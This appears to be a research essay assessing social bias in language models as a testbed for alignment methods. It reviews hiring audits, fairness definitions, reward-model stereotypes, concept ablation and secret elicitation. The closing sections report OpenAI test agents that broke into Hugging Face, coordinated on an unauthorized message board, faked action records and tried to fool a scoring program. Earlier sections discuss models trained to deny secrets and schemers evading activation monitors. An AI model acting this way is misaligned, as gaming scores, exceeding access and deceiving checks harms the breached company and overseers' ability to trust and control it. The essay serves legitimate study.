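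One of the study's authors suggested that the tilt could be unintentional. Educated people who write online tend to lean left, so a model that learns to write like an educated person may pick up their views. The author admitted that this could be completely wrong. The same author was surprised that Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had clicked "disagree" on the claim that companies had put substantial effort into reducing race and gender bias. It's unclear from a click what Shah disagreed with, but he is better placed than most people to know what developers do.

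Another commenter says the companies expected their models to learn a preference for white men from the training text, pushed them in the opposite direction and went too far. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* raises the same possibility. In its experiment, models rated women and people of color above white men when their application materials were identical.

If the companies overshot, the bias is still evidence of poor control, because they could change the behavior but couldn't stop at the right point. But if they were content with the result, we can't learn anything from the bias about the limits of their methods.

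### Signs of effort

A company content with a model's bias would have no reason to remove it from later models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of fictitious applications for real American jobs. Each pair had one application with a Black-sounding name and one with a white-sounding name. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored the white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favored the Black-sounding names by 0.6 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant preference by race or gender.

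We would expect this pattern if OpenAI had overcorrected and then fixed the overcorrection. But Gao and colleagues did not test whether post-training caused the changes, and GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023. Their prompts also gave few details about the job beyond the employer, title and location. The models in the earlier hiring study were most biased when the prompt also described the employer's culture, so GPT-5.4-mini might still be biased with such prompts.

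Differences between models from the same company make a deliberate policy less likely. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B favored Black-sounding names by 3 points, the largest such gap in the audit, but Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had no significant racial gap. If Meta had wanted its models to favor one race, it would presumably have wanted that in both. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku had no significant racial gap either, but it favored women by 5.8 points, more than any other model.

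A commenter on the hiring study argued that companies train political views into their models, and cited xAI's Grok as an exception that treated groups equally in moral dilemmas. Grok doesn't stand out in hiring, where Grok 4.1 Fast favored Black-sounding names by 0.4 points, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither gap remained significant after a correction for the number of models tested.

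Anthropic, at least, has known about this kind of bias since 2023, when its researchers found it in Claude 2.0 and tested instructions that might reduce it. Two years later, Claude 4 Sonnet was biased in the same direction. Anthropic may have tried to train the bias away and failed, or it may have measured the bias and then worked on something else.

Because models were nearly fair in simple tests, Karvonen and Marks infer that companies tried to make them fair. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the four open models accepted about 90% of applicants in those tests, which left little room for a bias to show.

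### The law as an incentive

Several commenters replied that companies can't accept bias in either direction, because many employers who use their models would then be breaking the law. One thought that corporations care more about legal liability than political ideology. Another doubted that the law settles the matter and quoted the writer Patrick McKenzie, who had met a surprising number of people with hiring authority in the United States who believed racial discrimination is legal if it is locally popular.

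Companies that sell screening software do face legal risk. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that one such company, Workday, must face class-action claims. But the plaintiffs allege discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers, so a company that feared a similar lawsuit might find a slight tilt towards Black and female applicants reassuring. The developer of a language model is also one step further from the hiring decision than the employer or the software vendor, so it may have less incentive to fix the problem.

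Researchers could take a biased model, train it as thoroughly as they can to ignore race and gender, and then look for any bias that returns in unfamiliar prompts. They would then know how much effort went into removing the bias, and wouldn't have to find out what the companies wanted. The hiring study already ran this kind of test with written instructions, but not with further training.

### Definitions of fairness that conflict

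Even a company that sincerely wants fair decisions has to choose what counts as fair. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job. In group A, 500 are qualified, but in group B only 200 are, perhaps because fewer of its members could afford the necessary course. A screening model selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in each group for interviews, so its error rates are the same for both groups.

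| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants interviewed | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Unqualified applicants interviewed | 100 of 500 | 160 of 800 |
| Total interviewed | 500 | 320 |
| Share of interviewed applicants who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

A recommendation from this model is much less reliable for group B than for group A. To make it equally reliable, the model could recommend only 40 of group B's unqualified applicants instead of 160. Then 160 of the 200 people it recommended from group B would be qualified, or 80%. But it would recommend 5% of the unqualified applicants in group B and 20% of those in group A, so its error rates would no longer be equal.

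No amount of tuning can avoid this conflict. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of its qualified applicants who get interviews, and f the share of its unqualified applicants who do. The odds that an interviewed applicant is qualified are

p/(1 − p) × t/f.

Equal error rates mean that t and f are the same for both groups. If the model interviews some people of each kind, the odds are then equal only if p is also the same.

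The hiring study used a different standard, that changing the name should not change the decision. The model in the table could meet this standard perfectly by judging only qualifications and still interview 50% of group A and 32% of group B. A company that wanted equal interview rates would have to make the model more lenient towards group B, and a test that swapped names would then show a bias in that group's favor. A bias found by such a test could therefore be a deliberate correction, although there is no sign that the companies in the hiring study were aiming for equal interview rates.

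Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in 2022 that there would be "endless political battles" over which biases are correct. He expected companies to make a single model display different biases in different markets. If they do, a researcher will need to know a company's policy for each market before calling the model's behavior there a failure.

### Opposite biases that cancel out

Developers can also miss a target because they measure it badly. This can happen with reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models that can score answers this way, including 16 built as reward models, and examined five of those closely.

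One of their tests used StereoSet, a dataset that pairs a stereotyped continuation of a text with one that goes against the stereotype. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a physicist getting ready for work is an older white man with glasses in one continuation and a young woman with perfect vision in the other. These pairs are matched much less closely than two copies of a résumé, since this example also changes the physicist's age and eyesight.

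The popular reward model Skywork-8B looked almost neutral overall. The table gives its log odds of preferring the continuation that goes against the stereotype, where 0 means no preference, and the corresponding percentages.

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Log odds | Share of pairs where it preferred the anti-stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 57% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 42% |
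| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 36% |
| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | −0.037 | 49% |

The model preferred stereotypes about gender and professions and avoided those about race and religion, so the overall figure was close to zero. A developer who looked only at that figure would conclude that there was nothing to fix. Developers could also disagree about the 57% for race, which is a success if the aim is to avoid stereotypes but a small bias in the opposite direction if the aim is to have no preference.

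Many of the other models had a similar pattern. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and 12 preferred occupational ones, while none significantly preferred the reverse in either category. For race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven avoided it. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that the data behind current reward models counteract racial and religious stereotypes but not those about gender and work. If so, developers may have tried seriously to remove some biases and hardly tried to remove others, and researchers who want a fault that survived a serious attempt would have to choose the bias carefully. However, several of the models share an origin, which may partly explain the pattern.

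A model can predict that an engineer is a man and still favor a woman who applies for the job, so these preferences don't contradict the finding that chatbots favor women in hiring.

Even two tests of gender bias can give different results. In one test, the reward model ArmoRM-8B treated sentences that differed only in a male or female pronoun almost equally. In another, StereoSet, it chose the gender stereotype about two-thirds of the time, more often than any of the other four models in the close comparison.

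Small changes in the prompt's wording also mattered. InternLM2-7B had seemed the best of the five at avoiding stereotypes, preferring the anti-stereotype in about 59% of all pairs, but this fell to about 45% when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation of the text. Under the original wording, the model had also preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotyped one 56% of the time. A developer who chose it for its low bias could therefore have rewarded a chatbot for irrelevant answers.

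### How much is left to fix

Xu and colleagues seem to have found plenty of bias left to remove in GPT-4o-mini. They tested it on BBQ questions where the text doesn't contain the answer. They offered it two people to choose from, without the option "unknown", and gave credit both for choosing against the stereotype and for declining to choose. The model scored 47%. A short warning about bias raised its score to 57%, and an instruction to think step by step about avoiding bias raised it to 92%.

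Much of this room for improvement comes from the prompt, which tells the model to choose one of two people. GPT-4o-mini's 47% is close to what random choices would score, so the model may have followed this instruction nearly every time and leaned only slightly towards the stereotype. The higher scores could come mostly from the model saying more often that nobody can tell, which is the right answer but doesn't show that its preferences between the two people had changed. The models were also small or, by 2026 standards, old, so a method that does well on these questions may have little left to correct in a current model.

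The same experiment suggests one reason why people disagree about how hard companies have tried. Xu and colleagues also trained four models with Safe RLHF, a general safety technique that rewards helpful answers and penalizes harmful ones. All four then scored lower on the BBQ questions, and Mistral's score fell from 81% to 47%. Perhaps the training made the models more willing to give the choice that the prompt requested. In any case, a company can work hard on safety training but do little about social bias, so its total spending on safety is poor evidence that it tried to remove social bias.

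### Whether disagreement makes bias more realistic

A defender of bias research can reply that disputed targets make bias more like the real alignment problem. People want different things from AI systems, and developers have to decide whose wishes count and what to do when aims such as honesty and harmlessness conflict. A testbed with one agreed target would leave out this difficulty.

This is a good reason to use bias to test methods for choosing between values, such as a procedure that combines many people's views into one policy. Fairness in hiring would be a hard test for such a procedure because some of the aims are mathematically incompatible, so no compromise can satisfy everyone.

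Disagreement about the target is a much weaker reason to use bias for testing methods meant to prevent a takeover. Hardly anybody disputes that an AI system should not seize power from the people who run it. The difficulty is making sure it doesn't, and arguments about the right interview rate don't resemble that problem. Those arguments may also put researchers off. One user of the LessWrong forum thought people might reasonably avoid the subject because it is so politically polarized, while another complained that the forum had been dismissive of research on bias until models began to favor non-white people.

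For methods that make a model follow a given rule, researchers can avoid most of the dispute over which target is fair by stating the rule in advance. They could train copies of one screening model towards three different targets: equal interview rates, equal error rates and decisions that don't depend on the applicant's name. To measure error rates, they would need applications with independent evidence of who is qualified. If the method reached whichever target they chose, it would be a reliable way to steer the model, even if people still disagreed about which target is fair. If every copy ended up with the same bias regardless of its target, the method would have failed.

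## Do methods that work on bias work on other misbehavior?

The most direct way to test whether bias is a useful testbed would be to try many methods on both bias and a more dangerous failure, then check whether the same methods work well on both. Researchers have rarely done this, but several groups have tried a method on a problem involving gender, fairness or political slant as well as on other misbehavior, with mixed results.

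### Removing a concept during training

SHIFT made a classifier ignore gender by switching off features and retraining it. In 2025, Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which applies a similar idea to a whole language model. Researchers choose directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept and remove them while the model learns a new task, so it can't learn to rely on that concept. Karvonen and Marks helped develop the method, and *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* lists it among SHIFT's successors.

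Casademunt and colleagues used it against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. In the original example, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving misaligned answers to unrelated questions about ethics and history. This did not happen when they trained a model on the same code presented as teaching material. The first model had apparently learned to act like someone with malicious intentions, as well as to write insecure code.

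Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, compare published results on this problem. After ordinary training on insecure code, 4.0% of a model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. Concept ablation reduced this to 0.5% or 2.4%, depending on how the researchers found the directions to ablate. The model also learned its task slightly less well, writing vulnerable code 85% to 87% of the time instead of 94%.

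Removing a concept can therefore work on misbehavior much closer to the alignment failures people fear than gender bias in biographies is. But stopping training early is simpler and may do nearly as well. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that early stopping usually prevented emergent misalignment completely, while the model kept over 90% of its task performance.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues developed a competing method, GRASP, which doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted concept first. They train the model normally and record how each matrix of weights changes. They then find the single pattern that accounts for the most change, written uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1. They expect this pattern to represent the persona, because every example pushes the model towards the same persona but teaches a different part of the task. Finally, they start again from the original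 model and remove the pattern from each training step g:

g′ = g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ

For instance, if u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), this sets the top right entry of a two-by-two matrix to zero and leaves the other three unchanged.

With GRASP, the model trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tried it on two problems in a smaller model. In one, training on bad medical advice made some of the model's other answers misaligned. In the other, training on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from right-leaning posts, moved the model's answers on subjects like immigration and gun control to the right. Political slant is an unwanted association similar to social bias, but it concerns opinions rather than the treatment of people.

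| Method | Misaligned answers after medical training | Rise in right-leaning answers after financial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.7% | 13.7 points |
| Direction removed during training | 1.3% | 12.3 points |
| Direction removed during use | 0.3% | 8.0 points |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 6.1 points |

Removing the direction during training cut misaligned answers by about half but political drift by only a tenth. A researcher who had tested only on political slant might have dropped a method that was moderately useful against misalignment. The other two methods did better on both problems. We can't tell which of them was better against misalignment, because their rates of misaligned answers, 0.3% and 0.5%, represent at most four answers each. Removing the direction during use also made the model refuse 65 of 800 questions.

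GRASP would not have fixed the models in the hiring study, because it is designed to preserve whatever a model contained before the new training. It might stop post-training from adding a bias. Editing activations can also remove a bias that is already there, so even methods that look alike may suit different faults.

### Drawing out what a model hides

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying they knew it. One learned from 500 questions and answers to assume its user was a woman, and another to assume its user was a man. A third kind gave hints about a secret word, and a fourth followed encoded instructions without revealing them. The researchers tested which techniques helped a smaller model guess each secret.

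Like a biased screening model, the gender models used information about gender that they didn't disclose. They weren't necessarily biased, though, since a user's gender can be relevant to a health question.

One of the most effective techniques was to write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This revealed the user's gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time but rarely revealed the secret word. Training had strongly discouraged the model from producing that English word, and the technique worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language. So a technique that worked on gender also worked on one of the other two secrets, and its failure on the third depended on how the researchers had trained the model to keep it.

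Tools that read activations helped less than this technique on gender and encoded instructions. In an earlier version of the experiment, they had seemed unrealistically good at finding the secret word because Cywiński and colleagues had trained the models on little except the secret, which left unusually clear traces in their activations. Mixing in ordinary conversations removed this advantage. Researchers who train a bias into a model could be misled in the same way.

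*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested a more general tool on the same secrets. The tool is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. It did better than earlier tools for reading activations on all three kinds of secret. For example, it identified 21% of the secret words, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool. It wasn't trained on activations from models that had been trained to keep secrets, so this is good evidence that one tool can work on both gender and other hidden information.

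They also used it on six models that they had trained on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. The tool received the difference between each model's activations before and after this training. It usually identified the subject of the training, which earned 2 points out of 5. A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model. But only one of the six showed emergent misalignment, so this was a poor test of whether a tool that can find a user's gender can also find general misbehavior.

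### Stronger models with weaker supervisors

To study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, researchers train a large model on a small model's answers and test whether it outperforms the small one. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this for fairness and three other properties, using a small model with 14 million parameters and a large one with 410 million.

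The fairness task was to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers measured how much more often a model predicted a high income for one sex than for the other, and could penalize this gap during training. For the other properties, they used different safeguards, such as training on deliberately misleading inputs. The table shows when the student did better than its supervisor.

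| Property | No safeguard | Safeguard for supervisor only | Safeguard for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness between the sexes | No | No | Yes |
| Accuracy on unfamiliar writing styles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy on misleading inputs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Not revealing private training data | No | No | No |

The fairness results correctly predict the privacy results in the first two columns but not in the third. With safeguards for both models, the student still reproduced private text in 26% of tests, compared with 14% for its supervisor. Larger models tend to memorize more of their training data, and better supervision doesn't remove that tendency, an obstacle that has no equivalent in fairness.

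The fairness result is also weaker evidence of learning from a supervisor than it appears. The student became fairer than its supervisor only when the researchers penalized the student's unfairness directly. They didn't test this penalty with an unmodified supervisor, so we don't know whether a fair supervisor contributed anything.

### Ten failures and one research process

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested a whole research process on social bias and nine other failures, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to train a small model, and tried to improve its scores on three to five benchmarks per failure.

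For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the gap training closed between the model's original score and a perfect one. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so a method that closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks but none on a third scores zero. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

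The same process therefore worked on bias and on failures much closer to those that alignment researchers fear. But the agents developed separate methods for each failure. Almost all their methods for sycophancy (98%) trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, while 95% of those for power seeking trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the existing literature on each failure, so the sycophancy methods might also have worked on power seeking. The main results also don't show whether the best method for bias would have reduced deception.

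In a further experiment, the agents found a training method that reduced all ten failures together in two larger models. However, they optimized it against all ten from the start. To learn whether bias is a useful testbed, researchers would have to develop a method on bias alone and then test it on the other nine.

Fixing one failure can also make another worse. Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains a misleading cue. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that this training can reinforce bad tendencies a model already has. If a model sometimes deceives people, training it to behave the same way in more situations could make it do so more often.

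### Whether bias scores follow other safety scores

Another approach is to compare scores across models. If the least biased models were usually also the least deceptive, reducing bias might be a sign of progress on both. *Safetywashing* (2024) is partly relevant but doesn't answer this question, because its analysis of bias measures how strongly the scores correlate with a model's general capability. The correlation was 0.33 for the decision questions from Tamkin and colleagues and −0.67 for a test of sycophancy, on which more capable models did worse.

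These two numbers say very little about how bias and sycophancy are related. If two scores have correlations r₁ and r₂ with capability across the same models, their correlation with each other can be anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

Here that is from −0.92 to 0.48. The less biased models could be much more sycophantic or somewhat less so.

The choice of bias test matters too. Scores on BBQ questions had a correlation with capability of 0.77 when the text contained the answer and −0.37 when it didn't. A better score on questions whose answer is in the text may therefore mean only that a model reads more accurately.

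More recent experiments suggest that failures often occur separately. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* examined 15 cases in which further training had made a model misaligned, less truthful or both, and only five showed both problems. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained models on good behavior that becomes harmful in a different context. Misaligned answers about gender equality rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%, whereas those about physical safety rose by at most 6.3 percentage points in the Llama models. Each subject had its own training data, which may explain some of the difference. A developer who measured only one of these effects would still have had little idea how large the other was.

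These results are evidence against using a bias score as a general measure of safety. They are weaker evidence against using bias as a testbed, because one method could fix two failures even if they rarely occur in the same model.

### Truth, belief and cameras

Marks expects SHIFT to fail at distinguishing a classifier that detects what is true from one that detects what smart people believe. He thinks an overseer could find the features each classifier uses but couldn't judge which of them are acceptable.

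In the biographies, different words signaled gender and profession, so an overseer could judge the features by reading the inputs that activated them. Truth and belief are harder to separate this way, because on statements that people can check, a feature for "true" and a feature for "smart people believe this" may respond to exactly the same inputs.

One commenter suggested that it would be a warning sign if a classifier used a feature for how smart the questioner is to decide on its answer. Marks hopes that researchers can learn to interpret a feature by looking at which features it depends on and which it affects. For example, a feature for belief might depend on information about what experts tend to get wrong. He and his coauthors automatically cataloged thousands of such connections, but he called the work "pretty slapdash" and didn't know how useful the results were.

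Marks is more optimistic about the vault, because the classifier's predictions of what the cameras will show have to depend on the cameras for every input, even when nobody has tampered with them. An overseer could therefore discover this dependence from ordinary examples, before any tampering occurs. Redwood Research has built a benchmark for detecting this kind of tampering, and Marks wants interpretability methods to beat every alternative on it.

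His optimism depends on the good classifier not needing the camera images. If it also uses them as evidence about the contents, both classifiers will have camera features, and the overseer will have to work out how each classifier uses those features. That is harder than finding a feature for "she" in a classifier that is supposed to identify professions.

Researchers could make a bias problem more like the problem of distinguishing truth from belief. Suppose they have an employer's opinion of each applicant and an independent record of how well those hired did the job. One classifier predicts performance and another predicts the employer's opinion. The overseer sees only applicants about whom the employer was right. If the employer's mistakes come mainly from racial prejudice, the overseer can look for a feature for race. If they come from many small prejudices about accents, hobbies and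 writing styles, there may be no obvious feature. A method that identified the classifier that predicts performance in the second case would give us more reason for optimism about distinguishing truth from belief than SHIFT's success with nurses did.

### Ways around a fix

The case for using bias methods on other misbehavior is strongest when the two failures have a similar mechanism. For example, researchers have used the same operation to remove a direction for gender and a direction for a malicious persona from networks. A method can work on both failures even if they differ in how serious they are or why the model produces them.

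But a fix can stop working as training continues. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested a version of their method that used labeled examples to find the malicious persona. After one pass through the training data, 0.6% of the model's answers were misaligned. After a second pass, 3.3% were, nearly as many as with no fix. The researchers think the model had learned to represent the persona in new directions. GRASP, which blocked a different pattern in each part of the network, didn't have this problem even after three passes.

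This could happen without the model having a goal, because training rewarded it for imitating the data and the fix had blocked only one way of doing so. Researchers could test for the same weakness with bias by editing a screening model to remove race, then training it on a prejudiced employer's decisions while leaving the edit in place. If the bias returned, they would know that the edit can't withstand further training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their improvements would last through extensive training on other tasks.

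A scheming model could deliberately work around a fix. It might learn how its developers read its activations and avoid producing the patterns they look for. None of the bias experiments test this. The experiments on secrets come closer, since those models had learned to deny what they knew, but not to evade any particular tool.

### Running the same methods on both

Researchers could settle much of this question by developing about 100 methods on social bias alone, then applying each to other failures without further tuning. The methods would include simple ones such as instructions and word deletion. For each failure, researchers would calculate the correlation across methods between scores on bias and scores on that failure.

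Researchers would need to test many methods to estimate the correlation between success on bias and success on other misbehavior. If the measured correlation were 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77 with 20 methods, and from about 0.34 to 0.63 with 100. The methods would also have to differ substantially, because 100 versions of one idea would probably succeed or fail together.

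This is now feasible. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, each limited to roughly 30 minutes of training on one processor. At that rate, training small models with 100 methods on ten failures would take about 500 hours of processor time. Some methods would need new data, such as examples of honest answers instead of fair ones, and researchers would have to decide beforehand how to choose that data. Otherwise they could gradually adapt each method to its new problem and mistake the result for transfer.

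They would then repeat the comparison on models trained to resist the methods. They could train models to pursue a hidden goal, describe the methods to them, and reward them for reaching the goal anyway. If scores on bias predicted success against sycophancy and reward hacking but not against these models, bias would be a good testbed only for misbehavior in models that don't resist. If the scores also predicted success against models that resist, the strongest objection to bias research would be much weaker. If they predicted neither, researchers who care about alignment would have little reason to test their methods on bias first.

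## How bias compares with the other testbeds of 2026

The value of bias as a testbed also depends on what else researchers could study. Karnofsky wanted to study AI systems that showed early versions of deception, but few existed when he wrote. By 2026, researchers could study sycophancy, run benchmarks that measure lying, train models to misbehave, or examine real agents that had taken unauthorized actions.

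| Testbed | Arises without being trained in? | Ground truth? | Pursues a goal? | Conceals? | Cheap for outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | Yes | Good for decisions, weaker for free text | No sign of one | Omits the cause, perhaps unknowingly | Yes |
| Sycophancy | Yes | Good if the test compares answers with and without the user's opinion | No sign of one | Often omits the cause | Yes |
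| Benchmarks of lying | In some benchmarks | Only if researchers know what the model believes | Often one that the prompt supplies | Yes, by definition | Yes |
| Models trained to misbehave | No | Good for what researchers trained | If trained to | If trained to | Yes, for small models |
| Unauthorized actions by agents | Yes, but training may have rewarded them | Good for actions, poor for motives | Yes | Yes, mostly from a scoring program | No |

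### Ten failures with public benchmarks

In Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, AI agents working as automated alignment researchers developed 1,601 training methods for reducing bias, sycophancy and lying. Chen, Wen and Kirchner give three reasons for choosing failures that already have public benchmarks. First, a benchmark shows whether a method has worked, which is much harder to establish for a problem like supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers. Second, people are slow at proposing and testing methods, so automation could save a lot of time. Third, the work is relatively safe to automate because success is measured by a benchmark rather than judged by a person who might miss the agents' errors.

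Social bias was one of the ten failures. The agents' best methods closed the following shares of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one:

- reward hacking, 96%
- deception, 82%
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material a model processes), 79%
- jailbreaks (helping with harmful requests that users have disguised), 67%
- social bias, 60%
- privacy violations, 57%
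- power seeking, 41%
- hallucination (making claims that a source doesn't support), 40%
- concealing uncertainty, 39%
- sycophancy, 26%

These numbers don't show that bias is easier to fix than sycophancy. The benchmarks differ, and so do the models, because for each failure Chen and colleagues chose a model with plenty of room to improve. Each number also comes from the best of many methods, so luck probably contributed. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but the best method for bias lowered a math test score by 5 points, a drop too small for their check to detect.

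They also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For social bias, none of the four human ideas scored above zero while preserving the model's abilities. But the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas the agents could revise theirs for up to 48 hours.

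In an early test on a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best data closed 65% of the gap on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version.

The agents' speed matters most for bias research. In less than seven hours, they found a method that improved every bias score they were working on, so lowering a bias score is a fairly easy test for a new method to pass.

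### Scoring bias and sycophancy

Letting a benchmark decide is safe only if its scores are right. The bias tests in Anthropic's study used a language model to judge whether letters, biographies and stories written by another model described people in stereotyped ways. They did not count hiring decisions. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reused these tests and classed all four as unvalidated, because nobody had measured how well the judge agreed with people. Chen and colleagues had checked about 25 examples and 25 responses by hand for each benchmark.

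Judges can also react to irrelevant features of the text. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports that judges found more bias when the text had typos and informal spelling, although the extra bias they detected may sometimes have been real and missed in the clean text. Counting how many decisions change when names are swapped avoids this problem, so the ground truth for bias is much better in decisions than in free text.

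Tests of sycophancy can also count ignorance as sycophancy. In one test, the user states a belief along with a question, and any wrong answer is counted as sycophantic, even if the model simply doesn't know the right one. Guo and colleagues showed how much this matters with a detector that estimates the probability that an answer is sycophantic. They measured how often it ranked a sycophantic answer above one that wasn't, where 50% is chance. Telling the detector the true answer raised this rate from 54% to 94% under the official labels, but lowered it from 71% to 29% under labels that recorded whether the answer had moved towards the user's suggestion.

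Researchers can fix this by asking each question with and without the user's opinion, just as they swap the name on a résumé. Sycophancy tests then have an advantage over hiring tests, because researchers know the right answer to a factual question, while a pair of résumés doesn't show who deserved the interview.

The two testbeds are otherwise much alike. Both faults appear in ordinary models, and outsiders can measure them by changing a few words in a prompt. A model can agree with somebody or favor a name without planning to. In both cases, its stated reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer, as the hint about a Stanford professor showed.

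### Lies and trained misbehavior

Some benchmarks of lying include an explicit instruction to lie. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) explains that others, such as MASK and DeceptionBench, put the model in a situation where it may lie without such an instruction. The prompt often supplies the motive, so the model may be pursuing a goal that the researchers gave it.

A false statement is a lie only if the model believes something else, and its beliefs are hard to establish. Researchers can't assume that its answer to a harmless prompt is honest, as *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) points out. They can ask the model how likely its statement is to be true, but the answer may depend on the wording. In *Confidently Deceptive*, models put the chance that their deceptive answers were true at about 5% to 12%, but reported 21% to 52% confidence when defending them.

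Hollinsworth and colleagues give several conditions under which a model counts as believing a statement. One is that the model had to learn that the statement was true to do well in training. Researchers can add such training themselves and then know what the model believes.

Researchers who train a model to misbehave can also choose its goal and teach it to hide that goal. This is affordable with small models and may take only a few hundred examples, as in the experiments on secrets. But the resulting behavior may be shallow or unrealistically easy to detect.

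### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

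About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. As far as METR could tell, nobody had built the internal model to demonstrate dangerous behavior, but training may still have encouraged the misbehavior. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training then reinforced the cheating.

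The agents were pursuing a goal in Karnofsky's sense, which was to get passing scores on their tasks. Many of the tasks seemed impossible. Of those they discussed on the message board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked. The agents were wrong about the check, and their efforts to fool the program did not improve their scores.

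The agents also tried to conceal what they were doing. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of their actions, although those the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. The agents were mainly trying to deceive the scoring program. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The reports also don't describe a long-term aim that the agents hid behind good behavior. So researchers can now observe goal-directed misbehavior in real agents, but this incident doesn't give them an example of a schemer.

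### Whether bias has lost its value

Bias appealed to researchers partly because they had few natural examples of failures closer to the ones they feared. The July transcripts contain plans, workarounds and attempts to hide evidence, none of which a biased résumé screener provides. Researchers who want to understand such behavior now have less reason to study bias instead. Bias may also be harder to find in newer models, as the audit result for GPT-5.4-mini suggests.

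The incident also shows how judging a monitor by whether it catches bias could mislead. The hiring models never gave race as a reason in their written reasoning, but one of OpenAI's agents wrote during the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized." OpenAI had not run its monitors on these evaluations. It says the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, so the estimate may be optimistic. Even so, dismissing monitoring because it misses bias would probably have been a mistake.

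Defenders of bias research can reply that it is hard to score a method on incidents. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits provided by the company. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them so long that AI agents had to do much of the analysis, and the agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. According to The Decoder, METR said a full investigation of such an incident, including its root causes, could take weeks or months. By comparison, Guo and colleagues put the cost of having language models score 19 benchmarks at about $19.

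The causes of an incident are also hard to separate. OpenAI's explanation includes training that rewarded cheating, tasks without a solution, very long runs and agents that adopted goals from one another. Nobody can tell from the incident alone how much each factor contributed. The 700 attackers also read the same message board, so they are not independent cases.

When researchers swap the name on a résumé, they know exactly what they changed and can repeat the test thousands of times, but they still have to vary the résumés. The 3,822 items in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* come from only 42 questions, each repeated with 91 pairs of names, so they contain much less information than 3,822 different questions would.

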